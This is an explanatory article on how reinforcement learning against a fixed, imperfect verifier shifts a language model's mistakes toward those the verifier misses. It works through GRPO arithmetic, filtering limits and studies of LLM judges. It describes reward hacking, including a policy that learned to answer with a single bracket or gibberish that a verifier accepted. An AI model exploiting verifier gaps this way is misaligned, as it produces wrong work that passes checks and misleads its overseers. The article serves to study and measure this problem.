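# How a Model's Mistakes Change When It Is Trained Against a Fixed Verifier

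## What is a verifier, and what does it mean for a model's mistakes to shift?

A verifier is a program or model that decides whether a language model's output counts as correct. Developers use verifiers to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, the verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. The verifier is usually right, but when it accepts a wrong answer, training can reward the mistake. Many training runs use a fixed verifier, which stays the same throughout while the model changes a good deal.

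*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a short Python program by ChatGPT that passes tests despite a mistake. The program is a solution to a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The program finds the common elements and sorts them, but its last line converts the result to a set, a Python data type that keeps no order. On three of the test inputs, the right answers are an empty list, [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. Python happens to return small numbers like these in ascending order, so the program passes. When Liu and colleagues used [6, 8, 1] for both lists, the numbers came out in the wrong order.

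Liu and colleagues were evaluating models, but if the same tests were used in training, they would reward this program every time the model wrote it. Zhang (2026) stresses in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a weak test suite rewards the same wrong program repeatedly, so the error doesn't average out over many attempts as a random one would. Zhang trained models on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with an average of 3.1 tests each. An extended version of the set adds about 105 tests per problem.

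### From a verdict to a change in the model

The model being trained is called the policy. For each problem, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and each attempt is a sample from that distribution. Each sample receives a number called the reward.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check supplies the reward. RLVR replaces the learned reward model normally used in training on human feedback with a verification function. In *Tulu 3*, this function gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. The formula gives the reward "if correct", but for school arithmetic problems the code only checks whether the last number in the output matches a stored answer.

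Much of the later work uses an update rule from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of outputs for one problem and the verifier gives each a reward r. The rule then computes an advantage A for each output i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in outputs with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing those probabilities.

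Suppose a model writes eight programs for the sorting problem. Three are correct and pass the tests, one is the program with the faulty last line, which also passes, and four fail. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failing one gets −1, so training reinforces the faulty program as strongly as each of the three correct ones.

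A wrong program that passes can get a larger advantage on a harder problem. Suppose only one program in eight passes, and it is wrong. The mean reward is now 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the wrong program gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. One of those seven may have been close to a correct solution, but the update still makes it less likely. If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the rewards for that problem don't change the policy, even if some of the passing programs are wrong.

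### Kinds of verifier and the errors they make

A verifier can accept a wrong output, which is called an accepted error or false positive, or reject a correct one, which is called a false rejection or false negative. Its true positive rate is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false positive rate, or miss rate, is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Some papers, such as *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), instead report the true negative rate, which is one minus the miss rate.

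*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives, for a simplified version of GRPO, that wrong outputs become rarer when the verifier's true positive rate is higher than its miss rate and more common when it is lower. This calculation treats all wrong outputs as one class. A verifier with a true positive rate well above its average miss rate can still accept one particular mistake every time, and it then does nothing to discourage that mistake.

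The usual verifier for mathematics is an answer checker, which extracts the final answer, tidies its format and compares it with a reference. Checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of checkers failing to match 0.5π with 90° and 3 hours with 180 minutes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits four checkers and traces many rejections to a full stop or a line break after a correct answer. Checkers also accept wrong answers, though less often. One of those four tolerates a relative difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000 but rejects 101 when the answer is 100. A checker can also crash without giving a verdict. Xin counts crashes separately from rejections, but if the training code turns a crash into a reward of zero, both deprive a correct output of its reward.

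Test suites run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They usually err by accepting a wrong program, because it can fail on an input that nobody tested. Bad tests can also cause them to reject a correct program. One MBPP problem is to find the longest run of capital letters in a string, and Zhang found a bug in the reference program behind the extended tests. As a result, 48 of the 102 extra tests for this problem have wrong expected results, so a correct program fails.

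Proof checkers come closest to certainty. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small core program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. People or models must first translate the problem into that statement, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how the translation can fail. The translator may leave out a hypothesis, write natural numbers where the problem has integers, or produce a statement that is vacuously true. The kernel then accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A bad translation can also turn a solvable problem into an unprovable statement, so no proof will earn a reward.

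A judge is a language model that acts as a verifier, with or without a reference answer. Judges can handle varied wording and tasks that have no single right answer. They tend to err by accepting bad outputs, and some accept outputs with no content. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it, so a plausible but invalid step can earn reward of its own. Process reward models can respond more to a step's surface form than to its logic.

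These tendencies have exceptions. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family. For instance, tests written by a language model often reject correct program repairs.

### Four quantities that can move separately

The simplest measure of a policy's mistakes is the error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. The error mix is how those mistakes divide into kinds, such as calculation slips and misreadings of the problem.

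Mistakes can also differ in where they occur. A mistake may be in the final answer, in reasoning that still reaches the right answer, or in program behaviour that no test exercises. Mistakes may also occur mainly on hard problems. Where they occur can change while the mix stays the same, as may happen when a policy stops making sign errors and misreadings on easy problems but keeps making both on hard ones. Whether faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer counts as a mistake depends on what the developer wants from the model. If valid reasoning is part of the task, an answer checker that accepts such a solution has made an error.

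The last quantity, the miss rate, is the share of the policy's current mistakes that the verifier accepts. It depends on both the verifier and the policy, and it can rise while the error rate falls. The table shows two ways training could go for a hypothetical policy that writes 1,000 programs at the start of training and another 1,000 at the end. The test suite stays the same throughout and accepts every correct program.

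| | Start | End, run A | End, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong programs that fail the tests | 360 | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong programs that pass the tests | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Error rate | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong share of all passing programs | 6.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

In run A, the number of accepted errors did not change. Training removed 300 of the mistakes that the tests catch and none of those they miss, and this alone quadrupled the miss rate. In run B, the number of accepted errors rose from 40 to 60. Both runs reduced the error rate to 10%, but run B would look slightly better to a developer who watched only the pass rate, which rose from 64% to 94% in run A and to 96% in run B.

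The overall miss rate is the average of the verifier's miss rates on each type of mistake, weighted by that type's share of all mistakes. At the start, 90% of the mistakes are of a type that the tests always catch and 10% are of a type that they never catch, so the miss rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 10%. At the end of run A, the shares are 60% and 40%, so the miss rate is 40%, even though the verifier's miss rate on each type is unchanged. In this sense, a policy's mistakes can shift toward those that a verifier misses even if the policy never learns a new way to be wrong.

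The bottom row of the table, the share of passing outputs that are wrong, explains some apparent disagreements between studies. Zhang tracks this share during training. In run A it falls while the miss rate rises, and in run B it ends where it started even though accepted errors become 50% more common. Huang and colleagues instead measured precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and found it was above 99% for rule-based answer checkers. An answer those checkers accept is therefore very likely to be correct, but precision does not give the miss rate. In run A, for example, precision is about 96%, yet the tests miss two in five mistakes.

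### Why accuracy on a fixed set need not last

Developers usually test a verifier before training, on a fixed collection of outputs with known labels. Its measured accuracy is an average over those outputs. When training changes how common each type of mistake is, the verifier's average accuracy on the model's outputs changes too, as in the table.

Training also produces outputs that the test collection never contained. Suppose the verifier always accepts a particular wrong output, which the policy produces once in 100,000 attempts. A test collection of 8,000 outputs would probably not include it. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and drew 64 outputs for each, so a single pass over data of that size would produce about nine million outputs, including this one about ninety times. Each time the verifier accepts it in a group where most outputs fail, it receives a large advantage,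 and the policy becomes more likely to produce it again. Huang and colleagues saw a verifier with improved accuracy on labelled data fail in this way after the policy began to answer with a single bracket or gibberish.

Correct outputs change as well. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. Mistakes of the same broad type can also become harder to spot. In tests that involved no training, Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch fewer of the errors that stronger models make.

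How much a verifier's accuracy falls during training is less certain. Gupta and Joshi treat the decline as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer, because the main evidence for it comes from a verifier that had no reference answer and wasn't used in training. The decline probably also differs between verifiers. A test suite gives the same program the same verdict throughout training, so its miss rate can change only if the policy writes different programs. A fixed judge is also consistent, apart from any randomness in its verdicts, but it responds to wording and style, so the policy has many more ways to change the judge's miss rate.

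The training reward does not show any of this, because an accepted error and a correct output add the same amount to it. Detecting the shift requires a hidden check, an independent test of correctness that is never used to compute the reward. Zhang took models trained on the original MBPP tests and scored them on new problems with the extended tests. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 training problems at each saved stage of a run, had the language model GPT-4o grade the policy's answers, and compared those grades with the reward. When the reward rises and the score on the hidden check does not, accepted errors are a likely reason. Hidden checks also have errors. The suite Zhang used for scoring includes the faulty capital-letters tests, so a program that passes the reward tests but fails the hidden ones needs a closer look before it is counted as wrong.

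## Which mistakes survive selection by an imperfect verifier?

In run B of the table above, correct programs and accepted errors both became 50% more common. An idealized form of reinforcement learning would produce this result if all 1,000 programs were attempts at the same problem. The verifier gives every accepted output the same reward, so training raises the probability of each by the same factor. Only the mistakes the verifier accepts survive, and their relative frequencies stay the same as in the starting model.

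### The best policy when drift has a cost

Take a single problem. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes output y, π(y) the probability under the policy in training, and r(y) the reward. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

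average reward under π − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy, π*, has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves

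β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar proof, but the result is older. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another gives their odds, as Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, do for single reasoning steps:

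π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

When the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds don't change. If the starting model writes a certain correct program fifteen times as often as a certain incorrect one that the verifier accepts, the best policy does too, for any β.

Suppose the reward is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones, and let a be the share of the starting model's outputs that the verifier accepts. An accepted output then has probability π₀(y) · exp(1/β) / (1 − a + a · exp(1/β)). As β approaches zero, this probability approaches π₀(y)/a and that of every rejected output approaches zero, which leaves the starting model restricted to accepted outputs. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that rejection sampling, which means drawing outputs until the verifier accepts one, produces the same distribution. The trained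 distribution is already close to this limit when β is 0.1, because exp(1/β) is then about 22,000.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes this restricted distribution as an explicit training target. Of all the policies that always pass the verifier, it is the closest to the starting model in KL divergence. The paper describes it as a filter that removes incorrect answers, which is accurate for its main application, proofs in Lean, as long as the formal statements are right. An imperfect verifier removes only the answers it rejects, so the incorrect answers it accepts remain.

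### Three types of mistake on one problem

Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 60% of its attempts. In another 25% it makes a basic mistake that gives wrong results on ordinary inputs, and the test suite misses 2% of these. In 10% it mishandles an edge case such as an empty list, and the suite misses 30% of these. In the last 5% it makes an ordering mistake like the one in ChatGPT's program, and the suite misses 80% of these. The suite accepts every correct program.

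The verifier accepts 67.5% of all attempts: the 60% that are correct, 0.5% with basic mistakes (0.25 × 0.02), 3% with edge-case mistakes and 4% with ordering mistakes. Dividing each part by 0.675 gives the policy in the limit, which is wrong 7.5/67.5 = 11.1% of the time. The table also shows two intermediate policies.

| | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 40% | 24.5% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
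| Basic mistakes, share of all mistakes | 62.5% | 48.9% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| Edge-case mistakes, share of all mistakes | 25% | 28.7% | 39.5% | 40% |
| Ordering mistakes, share of all mistakes | 12.5% | 22.4% | 51.9% | 53.3% |
| Miss rate of the test suite used in training | 18.75% | 38.5% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Miss rate of a second, independent test suite | 18.75% | 27.5% | 53.5% | 54.8% |

The model now makes far fewer mistakes, but ordering mistakes have gone from one in eight of them to more than half. Ordering mistakes also rose slightly as a share of all attempts, from 5% to 5.9%, while basic mistakes fell from 25% to 0.7% and edge-case mistakes from 10% to 4.4%. In the limit, a type of mistake becomes more common whenever its miss rate is higher than the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts, which is 67.5% here. On a harder problem where only 10% of attempts pass, any type that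 the tests miss more than 10% of the time would become more common.

The error mix changes only because the suite misses some types of error more often than others. If it missed 18.75% of every type, the error rate would still fall to 11.1%, but the three types would keep their original shares. A developer who knows only a verifier's average miss rate can therefore predict the final error rate on this problem, but not the mix of errors that remain.

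False rejections raise the error rate but don't change the mix of errors. If the suite also rejected a tenth of the correct programs, the error rate would end at 7.5/61.5 = 12.2% instead of 11.1%.

By the end of training, the suite accepts everything the policy writes, so running it again would find no mistakes. A developer might add a second suite. Suppose it has the same miss rate on each type of mistake and is independent given the type, meaning that once the type is known, the first suite's verdict doesn't help predict the second's. The second suite would have missed 18.75% of the starting model's mistakes but misses 54.8% of those that remain (0.067 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.533 × 0.8). In general, the miss rate rises from m to m + V/m, where m is the average miss rate across the original mistakes and V is the variance. Filtering with the second suite would reduce the error rate from 11.1%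 to 6.4%, whereas a developer who relied on the 18.75% figure would have expected 2.3%.

Verifiers' errors are unlikely to be independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics questions. A judge picked at random accepted a wrong answer about half the time. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, six or more of them would have accepted about 15% of the wrong answers, but six or more accepted a third. Replacing a single judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, so further verdicts can help when most judges don't accept the same wrong answers.

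### How accepted errors move to harder problems

Training usually covers thousands of problems, and filtering changes the mix of outputs much more for some problems than for others. Suppose that on problem A, 80% of the starting model's outputs are correct, 10% are accepted errors and 10% are rejected. On problem B, 10% are correct, 10% are accepted errors and 80% are rejected.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Both together |
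|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted share of outputs, start | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs, start | 11.1% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Accepted share of outputs, after filtering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs, after filtering | 11.1% | 50% | 30.6% |

Filtering doesn't change the error rate among accepted outputs on either problem, which stays at one in nine on A and one in two on B. But B's share of accepted outputs rises from about 18% to 50%, and its share of all accepted errors therefore rises from 50% to 82%.

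*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) derives a general formula for the size of this effect. The pooled share rises by minus the covariance, across problems, between the acceptance rate and the wrong share of accepted outputs, divided by the average acceptance rate. It therefore rises when accepted outputs are more often wrong on the problems that the model seldom passes. In their experimental setting, filtering alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points. Researchers who pool all problems could mistake this rise for a sign that the policy is learning to exploit its verifier, so Li and colleagues calculate the share for each problem and then average.

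The extreme case is a problem that the starting model never solves. If the verifier accepts one wrong output in a thousand and rejects the rest, every output of the filtered policy is an accepted error.

### The ceiling on best-of-N and resampling

Developers also use verifiers without training the model. In best-of-N, a model writes N outputs and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. In resampling, the model keeps trying until an output passes. Both can improve a model's answers considerably, but the errors that the verifier accepts limit the improvement.

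For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, let best-of-N pick at random among the accepted outputs and count as a failure if there are none. Let a again be the probability that an output is accepted, and c the probability that it is both correct and accepted. Iyengar proves that the probability of ending up with a correct output is

(c/a) · (1 − (1 − a)ᴺ)

The first factor is the verifier's precision on this model's outputs, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one output passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. In the example with three types of mistake, c is 0.6 and a is 0.675. Best-of-N succeeds 60% of the time with one attempt, 79.5% with two, 87.9% with four and 88.9% with eight. More attempts bring almost no further improvement, although a set of eight outputs includes a correct one 99.9% of the time. The remaining 11.1% is the error rate of the filtered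 policy, because best-of-N with many attempts and the filtered policy both draw from the starting model's accepted outputs.

For a verifier with no false rejections, Agrawal and colleagues write the same ceiling as p / (p + (1 − p)α), where p is the model's accuracy and α is the verifier's miss rate. They also prove that if the verifier never accepts a wrong output, false rejections slow best-of-N down but don't lower its ceiling. Many verifiers make both kinds of error, and then false rejections lower the ceiling too, as the 12.2% error rate above illustrates.

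Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for code. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as verifiers and the extended tests as the standard of correctness, with at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model. In many cases, the share of a weaker model's passing programs that were correct was lower than the accuracy of GPT-4o on a single attempt. Such a model can't catch up with GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, even with an unlimited budget. (Their "false positive rate" is the wrong share of passing programs, not the miss rate, and the two can rank models differently.)

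They also examined ten accepted errors by hand. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so it passed. Other programs mishandled an empty list or were too slow on large inputs.

More attempts can make results worse when accepted errors are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, nothing when no program passed, and a penalty for an accepted error. With a 4-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose as more attempts were allowed, because the models solved easy problems early and later passes came from harder ones. The same happens in the two-problem example, where 18.2% of passing outputs are wrong with one attempt each at A and B, 26.7% with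 up to five attempts, and 30.6% with unlimited attempts, the same as after filtering.

A verifier that gives a score, as many judges do, offers one more option, which is to demand a higher score. Dorner and colleagues work out how much this can help using the verifier's ROC curve, which plots its true positive rate against its miss rate as the acceptance threshold changes. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, a strict enough threshold makes accuracy perfect. Otherwise the ceiling is

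s · p / (s · p + 1 − p)

where s is the slope of the curve at its strictest end. The slope is the ratio between the rates at which correct and wrong outputs reach the very highest scores. Rejection sampling and best-of-N have the same ceiling, although rejection sampling gets there with fewer attempts when the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the threshold is relaxed.

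The top scores are hard to study because few outputs receive them. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ceiling on accuracy generally can't be inferred from results with few attempts. In one of their experiments, a small model answered a school arithmetic question, with several other models as verifiers. Best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for all the verifiers up to three attempts and then diverged. Iyengar found that the highest scores can also be unreliable. He used Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, and chose the answer it scored highest. This gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, worse than the 46–49% from a single judge call.

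Scores also change the result of training. Under the formula for the best policy, when β is 0.1, a wrong output that scores 0.2 higher than a correct one becomes more likely relative to it by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring outputs survive, including any mistakes among them. This is the basis of reward-model over-optimisation.

### Where real training departs from the filter

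The filter describes the best possible policy under a penalty, for a model that can adjust every probability freely. Real training runs don't meet these conditions and can end with more or fewer accepted errors than the filter predicts.

Some runs use a very small penalty or none. Without one, every policy that always passes is equally good under the training objective. In the programming example, these include a policy that writes only accepted ordering mistakes, one that is always correct, and any mixture of the two. Training could end at any of these policies, depending on the path it takes. Kruszewski and colleagues note that without a penalty, nothing preserves the starting model's diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward objective itself tends to make models settle on a few outputs, and that a penalty only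 counteracts this tendency.

Li and colleagues give the equation for a simple case, with one problem, no penalty and a separate adjustable parameter for each output. If the verifier accepts outputs 1 and 2, and V is the policy's current pass rate, then under very small training steps

rate of change of log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂) · (1 − V)

The more common output's lead grows until every output passes. This often favours correct answers, since a model's most common accepted output is often correct, but it can also favour a mistake. Suppose a model has hundreds of ways to write a correct program, each with a probability below 1%, and one accepted error that it writes identically 4% of the time. Under this equation, the error's lead over each correct program grows, even though the correct programs together are far more common. The effect would probably be weaker in a real language model, because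 similar programs share most of their tokens and an update that makes one more likely also makes the others more likely.

Developers who keep a penalty may change the reference model it uses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes ProRL, a method that periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy because the penalty would otherwise grow until progress stalled. In the idealized setting, these resets preserve the odds between accepted outputs but weaken the penalty's overall effect. Five rounds at β = 1, each trained to its best policy before a reset, produce the same policy as a single run at β = 0.2.

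Training also takes a finite number of steps and learns only from the outputs it samples. If a problem's accepted outputs have a combined probability of one in 10,000, fewer than 0.1% of groups of eight attempts will include one. The filter would raise the pass rate on that problem to 100%, but a real run may barely change it, so the hardest problems gain fewer accepted errors than the calculation suggests. Chance also affects whether errors or correct outputs become more common. On problem B, about 26% of groups of eight contain an accepted error and no correct output, and an update on such a group reinforces only the error. Groups with a correct output and no accepted error are equally likely, but if errors happen to lead early in a run, the tendency for common outputs to become more common can make that lead permanent.

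Finally, a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that rewards a mistake on one problem can make it more or less likely on others. Li and colleagues found that, in a very small model, this sharing could push the number of accepted mistakes above or below the level expected from filtering alone. The direction depended largely on how many problems had the same mistake accepted by the verifier.

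## Are the mistakes of stronger models harder to detect?

In the programming example with three types of mistake, the test suite's miss rate for each type stayed fixed, and only the mix of mistakes changed. In practice, a better model might also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Judges without a reference answer catch fewer of the errors that stronger models make.

### Fifteen models as writers and judges

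Zhou and colleagues used 15 models both to write solutions and to judge them. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the fifteenth was GPT-4o. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 multiple-choice problems in verbal and scientific reasoning. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The judges saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and they wrote an explanation before giving a verdict.

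When judging math solutions, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong ones by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend in all three subject areas. Their acceptance rates for correct solutions varied much less. Most judges accepted more than 70% of them, and the rate approached 100% for solutions by the strongest models.

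Strong models make most of their mistakes on hard problems, so the problems themselves might explain the trend. To compare the models on the same problems, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that every model had gotten wrong at least once. They gave each problem equal weight by randomly picking one wrong solution to it from each model, and averaged the results over eight such draws. In a separate analysis, they sorted problems by the models' average success rate. Judges recognized correct solutions more often on easier problems, but the share of wrong solutions they caught did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty.

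The result also held for a larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and for two other prompts, including one with an instruction to solve the problem first. Two reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, showed the same decline when used as judges. Unlike the other judges, they caught more mistakes on easier problems, so problem difficulty may affect them more.

According to the formula for the ceiling on best-of-N, a judge that accepts every correct solution and misses 32% of mistakes can raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 82%. If a stronger model is right 90% of the time and the judge misses 83% of its mistakes, filtering can raise accuracy only to 92%, compared with 97% if the judge still missed only 32%.

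Zhou and colleagues found that filtering solutions with a judge model helped weak and medium models most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 percentage points behind the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points. For strong models, the improvement from filtering never exceeded about 10 points, and replacing a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o made little difference.

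### Coherent solutions with one early slip

One of the mathematics problems is to find the probability that two people, each choosing at random from the first six primes, pick numbers with an even sum. Both numbers are odd with probability 25/36 and both are 2 with probability 1/36, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added a case it had just labeled as giving an odd sum and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this solution and worked out the right answer in its explanation.

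On the same problem, GPT-4o overlooked the case where both people choose 2. The rest of its solution was consistent, and it arrived at 25/36. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted this solution and repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd. The judge's other verdict showed that it could solve the problem, but this time it followed the solution's reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues think this pattern is general: strong models carry one early slip through a coherent solution, while weak models often contradict themselves. They had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, elementary slips in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. Stronger models made fewer of these surface errors.

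This change alone could produce the whole rise in the miss rate. Suppose a judge misses 10% of wrong solutions that have a surface error and 90% of those that don't. Its miss rate would be 32% for a model with surface errors in 72.5% of its wrong solutions, and 83% for a model with them in about 9%. However, stronger models may also write more fluently and confidently, which could sway a judge even when the mistake is the same. Rewriting weak and strong models' wrong solutions in one style, with the mistakes left in, would help separate the two effects.

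*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* documents a related weakness in models, which often overlook a small local error in a nearly correct solution. In its tests on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, models were often worse at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. They were also better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. Explicit grading criteria improved their accuracy.

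Newer and larger judges catch more mistakes. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small open models accepted flawed proofs an average of 13.3 percentage points more often than frontier models, but the two groups rejected valid proofs at similar rates. Some small judges copied out the flawed argument and endorsed it, much as Qwen2.5-72B did with the primes. With a varied set of prompts, even small models found errors reliably, so a miss rate depends on the instructions as well as on the two models. With one grading prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but a judge can also achieve that by rejecting almost everything.

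### Mistakes that a model repeats

Some methods detect mistakes without a judge by drawing several answers to a question and treating disagreement among them as a sign of error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the mistakes these methods miss. It calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of all errors.

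Tan and colleagues tested several error detectors, measuring the probability that each rates a wrong answer as more suspect than a correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a method based on disagreement between repeated answers scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors show no disagreement. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, is a more informative test because it does not rely on repeated answers. It also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.92 on inconsistent ones. Adding a probe that used a different model's internal activity on the same answers raised the score on self-consistent errors to 0.87.

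Errors of this kind can also persist through training against a verifier that catches them, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. Training often samples with more randomness than Tan and colleagues used, so some attempts would probably differ. But a very stable error could still go uncorrected for a long time.

### What the best models still got wrong in late 2026

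*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to about 86% when they had to answer each of the four variants correctly on all four attempts.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. In 40% of failures, the answer was nearly right, either off by one or with a single wrong element. This figure was 32% when a second model labelled the same failures. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had failed, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that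 are easy for people, also shows consistent weaknesses in models' perception.

An answer checker would catch a count that is off by one, because it has the correct number. A judge without a reference would have to count the objects itself and might make the same mistake. Longer reasoning may not help the judge much. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict 16-attempt measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision. These figures are for answering questions, and the effect on judging could differ.

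The results also roughly indicate how often mistakes persist. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, failed 2.2% of single attempts and had an average 2.1% chance of failing a question four times out of four, so nearly all of its mistakes were on questions it got wrong every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest, failed 31.3% of single attempts and had a 16.4% chance of failing all four, about half its single-attempt failure rate. For the other 16 models, this ratio was between 56% and 71%, with no clear trend from weaker to stronger.

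Persistent failures became much rarer in the best models, but the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted did not. The two measures differ, since a model can fail four times with four different wrong answers. The tasks also differ. Better perception can remove a counting error, but even a very capable model may repeat a false fact it has learned.

### Other explanations for the trend

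Part of the fall from 68% to 17% may come from similarity between the judge and the model it was checking. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, usually missed the mistakes of Qwen3-32B, which comes from the same developer, while Llama-3.1-8B comes from a different one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models and found that judges accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own, both within and between model families.

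Judges are most lenient toward their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were to judges in general. The odds that a judge would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. A judge that would otherwise accept 30% of wrong answers would therefore accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

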